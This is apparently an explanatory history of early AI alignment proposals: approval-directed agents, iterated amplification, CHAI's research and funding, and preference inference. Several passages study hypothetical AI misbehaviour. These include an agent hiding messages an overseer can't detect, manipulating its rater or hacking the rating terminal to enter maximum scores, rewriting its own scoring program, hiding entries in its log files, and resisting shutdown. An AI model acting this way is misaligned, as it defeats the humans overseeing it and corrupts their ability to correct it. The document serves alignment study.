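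Christiano proposed to implement this by letting Hugh consult Arthur while rating Arthur. Suppose Arthur proposes to sign a contract. Hugh asks another copy of Arthur to look for harmful clauses, and he can rate that copy's work with help from a third. In principle this chain never ends, but a developer can train the system with a finite number of ratings. Each time Arthur proposes an action, the real Hugh evaluates it with some probability, and a model learns to predict his judgements. As Arthur improves, Hugh gets better help and gives better ratings, which improve Arthur further.

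Christiano later developed this into iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In the amplification step, a person works with several copies of the current system to make better judgements than either could alone. In the distillation step, developers train a faster system to reproduce those judgements, and then they repeat both steps. Researchers have since tried the method on small problems. It is attractive because the overseer needs to be only slightly smarter than the agent at any stage, but errors can accumulate. If each of fifty rounds had an independent 1% chance of introducing an unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Later overseers therefore need to find the mistakes of earlier ones.

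Assistants can also help by disagreeing with each other. *Advisor games* describes a game for checking whether a system does a task, such as diagnosing a disease, in a way people can understand. A friendly advisor and an adversarial one each propose a decision, and a human judge questions both advisors before choosing between their proposals. A judge who really understands the friendly advisor's reasons should be hard to persuade to accept a bad diagnosis.

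However, a smart overseer with good assistants may still not know what the agent knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls this a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents and illustrates it with two examples. In the first, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over only part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions don't match the agent's, so it can't tell whether the part it received belongs to a correct solution. In the second, an overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but can't detect such messages. It has to give clean and tampered pictures the same score, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the messages out.

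The Sudoku problem is the easier of the two because the overseer can reward the agent for showing the rest of its solution. A commenter on the page noted that a short proof can show that a picture isn't clean but not that it is, and the agent has little reason to offer evidence against itself. The overseer could inspect the agent's reasoning as well as its answer, but would then have to understand how the agent reasons. MIRI included informed oversight in its 2016 agenda on machine learning systems.

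### Approval for the steps inside

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and the part of Arthur that makes the predictions may have a goal of its own. It might perform a calculation because the result will make its predictions more accurate. Christiano's answer was internal approval-direction, which makes Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur then performs the calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly.

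Christiano hoped that this would stop Arthur from exploiting errors in the ratings. Suppose an investment would ruin Hugh, but he would rate it 0.98 because he misunderstands it. A machine that only seeks high ratings might look for such investments and buy them. If Hugh also rates the steps of the search, he will disapprove of a step meant to find things he misunderstands. He might approve of an action chosen that way, but it would not have been chosen "for approved reasons", as Christiano put it.

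This works better against deliberate exploitation than against errors that a search finds by accident. Suppose Hugh badly overrates one action in a million. A machine that compares ten actions will almost never find one, but a machine that compares a billion will find about a thousand, which will tend to be near the top of its list. No single step in that search may look suspicious, so Hugh would have to disapprove of the size of the search or of always taking the top-rated option, and he would need to understand why these are dangerous.

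Approval also cannot guide every step. A program moves a number from one part of its memory to another because that is the next instruction, and asking whether Hugh approves would require moving more numbers. So at some level Arthur just follows instructions and rules of thumb. Christiano replied that the same is true of goal-directed programs. He gave the example of a function from his own work that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice, or to ask him when it was unsure.

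Some readers doubted that approval-direction is an alternative to pursuing a goal. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collected several of their objections. One is that taking the action with the most predicted approval is still maximising a score. An internally approval-directed agent might avoid this, because Hugh would disapprove of maximising, but the objectors add that nobody had written down the mathematics the agent would use instead, so it might turn out to maximise after all and have the usual problems.

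### Persuading the rater or seizing the ratings

Hugh's approval is a stand-in for good consequences, but the actions he rates highest may be the ones that don't lead to good consequences. Christiano discussed this in Arbital's *In defense of maximization*. He imagined a system whose overseer reviews a small fraction of its proposed actions before it takes them. The top-rated proposal might be one that the overseer misunderstands, or one whose supporting argument exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, just viewing the proposal might compromise the overseer's computer and give the system control of the ratings.

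Christiano gave four reasons for being less worried. First, the overseer rates actions and not outcomes, so the system has less room to satisfy its instructions in strange ways. Second, the overseer can ask AI systems of similar ability to point out misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, or can moderate an argument between two systems with rival proposals. Third, slightly weaker systems can check the rating process beforehand for problems that could not be fixed in time once they occurred. Fourth, the system can be approval-directed internally.

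Most of these defences depend on misleading proposals being easier to expose than to make. This is plausible for a contract with a harmful clause, which one advisor can point out, though less so for a long political argument whose claims are all true but selected misleadingly. The assistants also need the overseer's approval, so they may have their own reasons to mislead. Christiano did not consider the problem fatal, but he wrote that he would be more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

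A related dispute concerned the version of Arthur that learns from examples, in which Hugh can rate actions afterwards, including ones Arthur did not take. Christiano contrasted it with AIXI, a theoretical machine that maximises its total future reward, and claimed that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate the ratings. A commenter replied that Arthur looked very much like a version of AIXI that cares only about its next reward. Such a machine would not plan a manipulation over many actions, but a single action may be enough. For example, it could launch an attack that disables the rating terminal, takes as long as necessary to gain access, and then enters the maximum rating.

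Christiano agreed that learning from examples was by far the weakest version, but he thought the comparison missed a difference. Suppose one action raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, while a second action always scores 0.1 more than the first under the same standard. A machine that maximizes its rating takes the first, because the 0.2 rise outweighs the 0.1 difference. Arthur compares both actions under the same standard and so chooses the second, which scores higher whichever standard is used.

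The difference doesn't protect Arthur when manipulation would reverse Hugh's preferences. Suppose the real Hugh would rate an ordinary action 0.8 and a manipulative one 0, while a manipulated Hugh would rate them 0.2 and 1. A machine that maximises its next reward compares 0.8 with 1 and manipulates him. Arthur instead estimates the probability p that a manipulated Hugh will give the rating. Its expected rating is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p for the ordinary action and p for the manipulative one, so it chooses manipulation if p is above 0.5.

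But p depends on what Arthur is going to do, so Arthur's expectations can be self-fulfilling. If it expects to behave, p is low and it behaves, but if it expects to manipulate Hugh, p is high and it manipulates him. Christiano accepted that it was hard to know which would happen. He relied more on other protections, such as making each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control and asking Hugh to rate an action as if it had not happened. He saw outsiders as the main remaining weakness. Someone who took over the terminal could enter ratings that favoured the takeover, and if Arthur foresaw this, those ratings might influence it before they were entered.

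### Act-based agents

In a later post, copied on Arbital, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. All three focus on what the user wants in the short term. He called them act-based agents, a name he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI.

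An act-based agent aims to satisfy the user's short-term preferences on reflection, meaning the short-term preferences the user would have after careful thought. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a great deal of search. Christiano admitted that the boundary between short-term and long-term preferences was unclear, since a chess player can have preferences about making a move, keeping a bishop, winning, and living a fulfilling life.

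He expected act-based agents to tolerate large errors, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would disapprove of an agent killing them. He pictured the right interpretation of a user's preferences at the centre of a large crater of interpretations that are good enough. An agent anywhere in the crater would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would move it towards the centre.

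Christiano reported that Yudkowsky objected to this optimism because a system that predicts human approval might learn the general rule that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). It could then apply the rule with a version of utility slightly different from the human one, and predict that people would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano thought this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the question was whether it is hard for a machine to recognise an error so obvious to people.

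Ryan Carey, commenting on the same post, showed when each position might apply. If an agent picks from the range of things people normally do, an action close to a good one will probably be good too. If it searches all possible actions for the highest score, it may end up far outside that range, where its predictions are least reliable. Yudkowsky's objection therefore requires the agent both to learn a wrong general rule and to search widely enough to find a case where the rule differs sharply from human approval. More examples of ordinary behaviour might not reveal the error, because the wrong rule may fit ordinary behaviour very well.

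Act-based agents give up some foresight for this robustness, because they look only as far ahead as their users do. Christiano thought this was acceptable as long as people were not too far behind the machines, for instance if a person needed a few days to evaluate a decision that a machine made in seconds. He thought the approach had to work only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable and had better ideas about AI.

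### Doubts and a withdrawn section

*Approval directed agents* ends with three main concerns. The first is whether such an agent would generally be as useful as a goal-directed one, or only with an extremely powerful overseer. The second is whether developers could define the agent by examples, or whether the machine would first need to share a vocabulary with them. Christiano was cautiously optimistic about both. The third, which he considered probably the most important, is whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

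The post also discussed black-box search, in which developers try many possible agents and keep those that behave well, without understanding how they work. In 2014 Christiano thought this probably could not produce approval-directed agents, because data on approval would be scarce. The search would also favour agents that pursued whatever measure of approval the developers used, and an agent that did so in tests might behave differently elsewhere. Evolution similarly selected people for reproduction, but they don't reliably maximise their number of descendants. He added that the last difficulty also affected goal-directed agents, and that he did not expect developers to build whole systems this way.

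Christiano later added a note withdrawing the section's conclusions. He now thought that developers could probably build approval-directed agents with powerful black-box search or with gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small adjustments. His priority was now either to make this work or to understand exactly what the obstacles were. He expected to publish the results by the end of 2016, so the note dates from that year or earlier. In another note, he said that learning from examples, which he had called the hardest case, was the closest match to the systems he now had in mind.

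The change made the proposal much more relevant, since developers went on to use gradient descent to build their most capable systems. But the note doesn't explain how to overcome the difficulties he had listed. An agent can still earn excellent ratings in every test for reasons that won't hold afterwards, and a developer who can't see inside it has no direct way to check.

Christiano's blog covered much more than approval-direction. The index in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists about forty posts, including "Against mimicry" and "Efficient feedback".

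### A defence from 2026

Some researchers who reject Christiano's later methods still find the original idea valuable. One is Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI with brain-like learning algorithms safe. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he doubts that any of the IDA algorithms would work very well, but thinks human psychology contains something like an approval-directed agent.

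Christiano begins with a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. A machine that maximises the output of a scoring program will rewrite the program to give higher scores. The remedy is to have the machine judge every plan with its current scoring program, which gives a low score to rewriting that program. Similarly, a machine that maximises a person's evaluation will deceive or brainwash that person. If it instead judges every plan by what the person would say about it now, brainwashing them gets a low score too.

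Demski saw two difficulties with this remedy. Nobody could employ enough people to inspect the billions or trillions of plans that a machine would consider, so the machine has to learn a substitute for the human judge, and the substitute may be wrong. The substitute is also limited to the overseer's knowledge, so it can't evaluate a plan that the overseer would not understand, such as one that uses an unfamiliar method in nanotechnology. Christiano's first post had described the same limit in a less demanding setting.

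Byrnes's example of a mind that works this way is a man called Alex, who takes pride in his honesty because he admires Hugh, who prizes it. Byrnes named Hugh after Christiano's overseer. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to win it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick might impress the real Hugh later, but the Hugh Alex imagines is appalled as soon as Alex thinks of it, before he can carry it out.

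The example supports the claim that an intelligent mind can care about someone's approval without always wanting to manipulate them, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism is reliable, since people sometimes deceive those they admire. Byrnes accepts that Alex's other motives might outweigh his pride, and claims only that the imagined judge pushes Alex away from the plan.

A commenter pointed out that the imagined Hugh has no built-in connection to what is good. If Alex misremembers what Hugh values, or Hugh was wrong to begin with, nothing in the mechanism corrects the error. Christiano's version partly addressed this, because the real Hugh kept rating some of Arthur's actions. Byrnes replied that his essay contains no plan for making AI safe, and that he studies human motives to learn how they work, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building an aeroplane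 that looked like a bird.

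## The founding proposal of the Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to develop the idea that machines should learn what people want and remain unsure whether they have learned it correctly. This was nearly the opposite of Christiano's approach, in which Arthur was designed to work without knowing what Hugh ultimately wants.

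Russell's proposal for the centre does not appear to be public, but two other documents give a fair idea of what he planned. One is his earlier proposal, "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", for which the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $342,727. Kumar (2016) reproduces its summary and technical abstract in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*. The other is Open Philanthropy's page explaining its grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre. Any reconstruction from these is approximate, because the earlier proposal was for a smaller project and the Open Philanthropy page lists only topics that the centre "may focus on".

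### The four objectives of Russell's earlier proposal

Russell's first objective was a mathematical framework for asking basic questions about value alignment. Its core was a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a person and a robot both pursue the person's goal but only the person knows what it is. The extension accounts for differences in what people and machines can do, and in people's motives. A robot that sees someone drink coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee for itself.

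The robot also shouldn't take requests too literally. Russell's favourite example was King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. "What we ask for is evidence for what we really want," he told Kumar. A robot that treated the wish this way would have suggested that Midas point at the objects he wanted turned to gold.

The second objective was to develop and test methods for aligning a machine's values, explicit or implicit, with people's. A robot vacuum cleaner has only implicit values, because it follows a procedure that its designers expect to produce a clean floor but doesn't represent a clean floor as a goal. If a kitten has made a mess on the carpet, the robot will spread it around the room.

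Russell's third objective was to understand how the harm to people depends on both the degree of alignment and the machine's ability to make decisions. Suppose a city wants fast deliveries and quiet streets, but gives its planning program only the goal of fast deliveries. A weak program finds a plan with 3 units of benefit from speed and 1 unit of harm from noise, so the city gains 2. A stronger program finds a plan with 5 units of benefit and 9 of harm, so the city loses 4. Both programs had the same wrong objective, but the weak one couldn't find the plan that did more harm than good.

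The last objective concerned the computational limits of people and machines. Russell points out in his summary that people's failure to cure cancer is no evidence that they don't care about it.

An observer's estimate of what people care about can depend heavily on what it assumes about their abilities, as an example with invented numbers shows. The observer starts with a 50% probability that people care greatly about curing cancer, and assumes they would never find a cure if they didn't. If it thinks that people who cared would have had a 99% chance of finding one by now, the lack of a cure lowers its estimate to about 1%. If it thinks they would have had only a 5% chance, the estimate falls only to about 49%.

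The observer therefore needs information about how hard the task is for people before it can infer anything from their failure. But if it excused every failure, it would never detect when people really don't care.

Russell also planned to study machines' computational limits, using two older ideas, bounded optimality and rational metareasoning. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program could do better on the same hardware in the same circumstances. Rational metareasoning is deciding what to think about and for how long. For example, if an ambulance dispatch program needs another minute to find a route that is 20 seconds faster, it should send the ambulance now. The "moral metareasoning" of the title applies this to ethical decisions, where a machine may do harm by deliberating too long about the right action.

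### The four topics of the launch grant

The first topic on Open Philanthropy's page is value alignment through methods such as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from multiple sources, including text and video. A robot in one household observes only a few people, while books and films show how many more behave and how others react. But such records are unrepresentative, since newspapers report plane crashes and ignore safe landings. A machine that learned from them would need to consider why someone had recorded each event.

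Another topic was goals that depend on partially observable and partially defined terms, with "health" and "death" as examples. A medical system can measure blood pressure but can't observe health directly. People also disagree about what the word means, for instance whether someone with well-controlled diabetes is healthy. Defining health as a few measurements would risk the same problem as scoring a vacuum cleaner by the dirt it collects.

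The page also lists the structure of human value systems and the implications of limited computation and inconsistency. Inconsistency is arguably harder to handle than limited computation. A person who can't work out how to cure cancer may still have a clear goal, but someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no ranking for a machine to discover.

The remaining topic was conceptual questions about ideal value systems, trade-offs among people and the long-term stability of values. The four objectives of the earlier proposal do not include trade-offs among people. Any machine that serves more than one person must make these trade-offs, and better observation won't resolve them, because a machine with exact information about what two neighbours want must still decide whose wishes to favour when they conflict.

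### The case for an academic centre

Open Philanthropy wanted the centre to help establish AI safety as a research field. It expected the centre to make it easier for curious researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps make it their career, and to let those already committed spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the field's place within mainstream machine learning and AI.

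Open Philanthropy's early research on philanthropy suggested that successful attempts to build a field very often included new academic centres. This is limited evidence, because unsuccessful attempts may have created centres just as often. A more specific reason to support this centre was that Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Russell also had seven collaborators at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, including Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and cognitive scientist.

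Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, if fully funded. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, enough to cover more than half of the first year's budget but only about 16% of the later one. Besides the Future of Life Institute's grant, he had about $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had committed most of this money or soon would. He had also applied to a very competitive National Science Foundation programme for $7 million to $10 million over ten years.

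### A forecast without a published result

Open Philanthropy was experimenting with numerical forecasts so that it could later check its own judgement. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, two conditions would both hold: the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisors would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

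The spending condition was probably harder to meet. One favourable advisor would satisfy the other condition, but the centre needed almost $900,000 a year on top of the grant to reach $2 million. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder that would consider giving it substantial support soon.

The funder does not seem to have published the forecast's outcome. One outside reviewer put the centre's spending at $2 million in 2019 and $1.65 million in 2020, when the pandemic kept spending about 20% below plan. The forecast's deadline was August 2018, so the centre reached the spending threshold at about the right time, though possibly some months late. It very likely met the condition on reputation, since its researchers had by then published at several of the most selective AI conferences.

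The centre remained much smaller than Russell had hoped, and it depended heavily on its first funder, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a five-year grant, now listed as $11,955,246 after a revision in April 2024, or about $2.4 million a year. This was roughly a third of the $7 million Russell had envisaged. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) dates the award to January 2021. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, the centre had received more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy and about $900,000 from two other funds. Some help also came indirectly, for example through Open Philanthropy's $705,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which hired machine learning researchers and supported the centre.

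### Which topics the centre pursued

The best record of the centre's research is its own progress reports, which naturally present it favourably. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) describes the first four years in detail but leaves the Michigan and Cornell groups out of its list of specific results, so a topic missing from that list may have continued at either university. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) largely repeats the earlier description, including the staff numbers, so its new evidence is mainly the 54 papers from July 2020 to December 2021.

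The mathematical framework became the centre's main line of work. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan published the first version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in 2016. The centre's researchers later generalised it into the assistance game and extended it to people who are uncertain about their own preferences. They also used it to study when a machine would let people switch it off.

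The center's researchers also developed several alignment methods. In inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as imperfect evidence of the true one, reliable mainly in situations like those it trained in. A delivery robot tested only on grass and paving should therefore be cautious when it first comes to a pond. Another method infers preferences from the state of the world alone. From a path worn around a flower bed, a robot could infer that people don't want to trample the flowers, even if it has never seen anyone walk there.

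Progress on the relationship between alignment, capability and harm was less direct. Studying it requires a measure of how far a machine's objective is from the right one. In 2021, about six years after Russell won the grant, Adam Gleave and colleagues presented a way to quantify differences between reward functions.

The centre paid much more attention to human limitations than to those of machines. Researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often, with some random error. If someone can pass a tree by any of nine nearly identical routes on the left or one equally good route on the right, this model predicts that she will go left 90% of the time. In *LESS is More* (2020), Andreea Bobu and colleagues corrected the model to account for similar options. Bounded optimality, by contrast, was still on Russell's list of open questions in 2020. He asked whether the theory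 could cover machines that play assistance games, and how such machines should act when they are much less or much more capable than the person.

Learning values from text and video seems to have faded as a separate project. None of the main results in the 2020 report is about it, and Russell still described extracting preferences from documents and media as a capability to work towards. Members of the centre soon used text in another way when they wrote *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* with Dan Hendrycks and others. The paper tests language models' judgements of written moral scenarios. These models had learned from text by predicting words, not through IRL. The problem of partially defined terms such as "health" has no obvious follow-up in any of the reports.

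Trade-offs among people became a substantial topic. Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Russell studied how people with different beliefs could share control of a machine. Suppose Ann is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow and Ben is 90% sure it won't. If their robot does what Ann wants when it rains and what Ben wants when it doesn't, each expects a 90% chance of getting their way, compared with 50% with a coin toss. Both would therefore accept the arrangement, even though one of their forecasts is badly wrong.

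Work on the stability of values came later. Russell acknowledged in 2020 that the first version of the theory assumed fixed preferences, so it might not stop a machine from changing what people want. By 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues at the centre were estimating how recommender systems, which choose what people see online, shift users' preferences, and were working out how to penalise such shifts.

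### New topics and new people

Neither founding document mentions interactions among several AI systems, which became one of the centre's main concerns. Critch had taken leave from MIRI to help launch the centre and became its first research scientist in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. He brought a project on how two programs can cooperate by inspecting each other's code. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked how technical research could reduce risks to human survival and introduced the term "prepotence", roughly the power to transform the world in ways that people can't control. A system could have this power without being superintelligent. Russell drew a further point from their analysis, that separately built systems might interact in ways nobody had examined, and made it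 part of the centre's future agenda.

The centre also began attacking existing systems to find their weaknesses. *Progress Report* (Russell 2023), apparently the latest in the series, describes a simple strategy that defeated superhuman Go programs but would not have fooled a human player. That year the centre also worked on recommender systems and the social effects of AI, and Russell and his colleagues were advising governments on regulation. If the Longterm Wiki's machine-written summary from March 2026 is accurate, more recent work includes methods for deciding when an AI system should hand control to an expert. This is close to the original idea of a machine that is uncertain about what people want.

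The field developed much as Open Philanthropy had hoped. Attendance at the centre's annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it was held online, and a little over half of that year's participants reported significant changes to their work as a result. The organisers chose participants partly on the recommendation of earlier ones, so many were probably already receptive. Former students' careers are stronger evidence. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, and Jaime Fernández Fisac, whose interest began with Russell's 2016 course on human-compatible AI, became one at Princeton. Some of these people might have worked on safety even without the course and the centre, which gave them a place to start.

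Russell's larger ambition, stated in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published, was to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". This has proved much harder to achieve. He conceded in 2020 that most AI researchers probably wouldn't abandon fixed objectives until they saw convincing evidence that his alternative worked in practice. In 2023 the most prominent systems were large language models, which Russell described as working according to unknown principles and which nobody could yet prove to be beneficial.

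## Other short statements of 2015 and 2016

Russell hoped for machines that people could prove beneficial. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, had already discussed how much such a proof could establish, and its conclusion was somewhat discouraging. Three other texts from 2015 and 2016 addressed related problems: an article by two prominent AI researchers, a paper on inferring the wishes of people who make mistakes, and MIRI's second technical agenda.

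### Four questions about a self-driving car

The survey divided the technical research into verification, validity, security and control. To see how these differ, suppose a manufacturer requires its self-driving car to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front.

Verification means showing that the software meets this requirement, usually on the condition that the car's surroundings satisfy certain assumptions. For example, the manufacturer might prove that the car keeps its distance whenever the road is dry and the sensors work. Programmers had already checked an entire operating-system kernel, the core program that manages a computer's hardware, against a mathematical specification. Software that learns was much harder to verify. The existing guarantees mostly covered unrealistically simple settings, and even there they required an impractical number of examples.

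A verified car can still behave badly, which is the problem of validity. One of the assumptions may be false, for example because the road is icy. The requirement may also be wrong, for instance if the car keeps its gap by stopping on a railway crossing. Another proof won't fix a wrong requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of good behaviour to check it against.

Security concerns deliberate interference, such as a hacker who feeds the car false readings to make it brake. A hacker, like ice, can defeat the assumptions behind a proof, but the hacker searches for the assumption that is easiest to break. Control concerns whether people can intervene when a car on the road is doing something wrong. A passenger who has been reading for an hour can't safely take the wheel in a second, so the contributors suggested research on the handover between car and driver.

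They then asked the same four questions about machines that might outperform people at most tasks. Verification would have to cover programs that rewrite themselves, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious way of using one formal system to establish that a similar one is reliable. Validity would involve goals too complicated to write down. Even a complete body of law would make a poor goal, because lawmakers expected people to interpret it flexibly. Security would include defending against the machine itself, and they asked whether an AI could hide entries in its own log files by inserting control characters. Control would require corrigibility, meaning the system doesn't try to stop people from switching it off or changing its task. The survey also listed questions about employment, law, forecasting and policy.

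The contributors argued that a non-negligible chance of such machines arriving was enough to justify this long-term work, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They added that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. The insurance comparison is incomplete, though, because a homeowner knows that the policy will pay, while the paradigmatic gap makes it uncertain whether early safety research will prove useful.

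### Five risks and a disputed remark

Tom Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2015, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was a former president. In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), they imagined a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. The car might take this literally and drive at 125 miles an hour. They named this type of failure after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop.

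Their other four classes of risk were programming errors, cyberattacks, shared autonomy, and the effects of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth. Shared autonomy is risky when control passes quickly between a person and a machine. In some airline accidents, for example, pilots misunderstood the situation when they took over from the autopilot.

These classes match the survey closely. Programming errors belong under verification, the airport car under validity, cyberattacks under security, and shared autonomy under control. The survey covers economics separately. Dietterich and Horvitz were among the first to sign the institute's open letter, so they may have known this scheme. But their reference list doesn't include the survey, and anyone who thought about software accidents could have arrived at similar headings.

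Their most specific technical suggestion was self-monitoring. A second process would continuously compare the AI system's actions with the designer's core intentions, and intervene or raise an alarm if the two diverged. This fits Dietterich's remark, in an Oregon State University release, that the biggest risk is algorithms that may not always work. He wanted systems that stay safe even when their AI components make errors. In a video accompanying the article, he gave the example of a medical program whose patient has a new disease.

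A monitor would stop the car from going 125 miles an hour if the monitor's designer had included the speed limit. It would miss a car that obeys the limit but frightens cyclists, unless the designer had thought of that too. Monitoring therefore works better against faulty execution than against incomplete instructions. To deal with incomplete instructions, Dietterich and Horvitz wanted machines to work out what people intend and to stop and ask when unsure.

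An earlier version, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2015, caused an argument about their attitude to long-term worries. Someone posted an excerpt on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, as evidence that the two were playing down the danger. The thread is now called *(misleading title removed)* because other readers objected. One of them, apparently Steinhardt, complained that the excerpt broke off in the middle of a paragraph that called for greater efforts. The original poster replied by quoting the article's statement that "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction". Both had a point, because the article did call for greater efforts, but only against programming errors, cyberattacks and machines that take instructions too literally, which were the only three risks it listed.

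The remark about science fiction does not appear in the October article. Dietterich and Horvitz now wanted computer scientists to investigate any way that people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if they judged the risk very small and distant. They still considered near-term risks more important. They doubted that a machine could repeatedly redesign itself into something vastly more intelligent, because this seemed to conflict with known limits on how efficiently algorithms can learn and reason, but they conceded that nobody had studied the question formally. Such limits don't show how far above human ability a machine could get before reaching them, so the argument is less reassuring than it may appear. Dietterich and Horvitz also warned that a system with access to weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

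### Why Alice ate the donut

Almost every passenger wants to arrive alive, so a machine can interpret the order to drive to the airport without knowing much about the person who gave it. Other wishes vary from person to person, and the machine has to infer them from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) argued that a machine may get these wishes wrong if it treats people's mistakes as random. A man who smokes every day but wishes he could quit is making the same mistake repeatedly, so a program that treats all mistakes as random may infer that he values smoking.

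Evans and his co-authors allowed for two kinds of systematic mistake, false beliefs and excessive weight on immediate rewards. They modelled the second with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

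In their main example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and eats there. An identical donut shop was closer to her starting point, so her route was inefficient whichever food she preferred. Some invented numbers show how impatience can explain it. Suppose k is 1, and Alice values a donut at 6 and the café's meal at 15. The nearer donut shop is 4 steps from her starting point, the other is 5 and the café is 8. At the start, the options are worth:

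Nearer donut shop: 6/(1 + 4) = 1.20

Second donut shop: 6/(1 + 5) = 1.00

Café: 15/(1 + 8) = 1.67

Alice heads for the café. When she reaches the second donut shop, the café is still 3 steps away:

Donut: 6/(1 + 0) = 6.00

Café: 15/(1 + 3) = 3.75

She goes in, though she had not expected to. With the other numbers fixed, she would take this route only if she valued the café's meal at between 10.8 and 24. Below that range she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and above it she would have resisted temptation. An observer who understands her impatience can therefore infer that she prefers the café, even though she ate the donut.

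Beth has similar preferences but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the second shop. If that route takes 10 steps, the café is worth 15/11, or 1.36, which is still more than the nearer donut shop. Her detour may also have other explanations. For example, if it leads past a noodle shop that has closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure.

Evans and colleagues' program models many hypothetical people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and tendency to make random errors. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route and gives more weight to those more likely to take it.

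The researchers compared the program's inferences with those of human volunteers. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. They rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who were not given this background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned preferences and false beliefs more often than temptation. The program's calculations also favored preferences and false beliefs in that case. Observers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same walk depending on what they already know.

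A third experiment showed 50 people an agent who ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people chose the café. A program that allowed only for random errors inferred a preference for donuts. The margin of error for a simple sample of 50 is about 14 percentage points, twice the figure in the paper, so the human result is too close to half to establish what most people would infer. But if people had assumed that a person's most frequent choice is her favourite, nearly all of them would have answered donuts.

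Agreement with people is also an imperfect test, because people misread each other. Evans and colleagues included finding a better standard and more realistic settings among their priorities. Their program also needed someone to specify which kinds of mistake to consider, and a later impossibility result shows that behaviour alone cannot supply this information.

People's mistakes can also change with practice. A beginner at chess may badly want to win and still lose her queen in every game. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how an observer can infer the goals of someone still learning to act well. They proved guarantees for some methods and proved that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

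### MIRI's eight research areas

A machine may acquire a wrong goal no matter how carefully its developers teach it to interpret behaviour. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the 2016 MIRI agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, proposed research on specifying the right goal and on limiting the damage from a wrong one.

| Research area | Aim | Posts by Christiano cited |
|---|---|---|
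| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when the training examples leave the answer open, and ask a person | 1 |
| Robust human imitation | Do what a trusted person would do after some thought | 1 |
| Informed oversight | Help an overseer judge the system's actions accurately | 3 |
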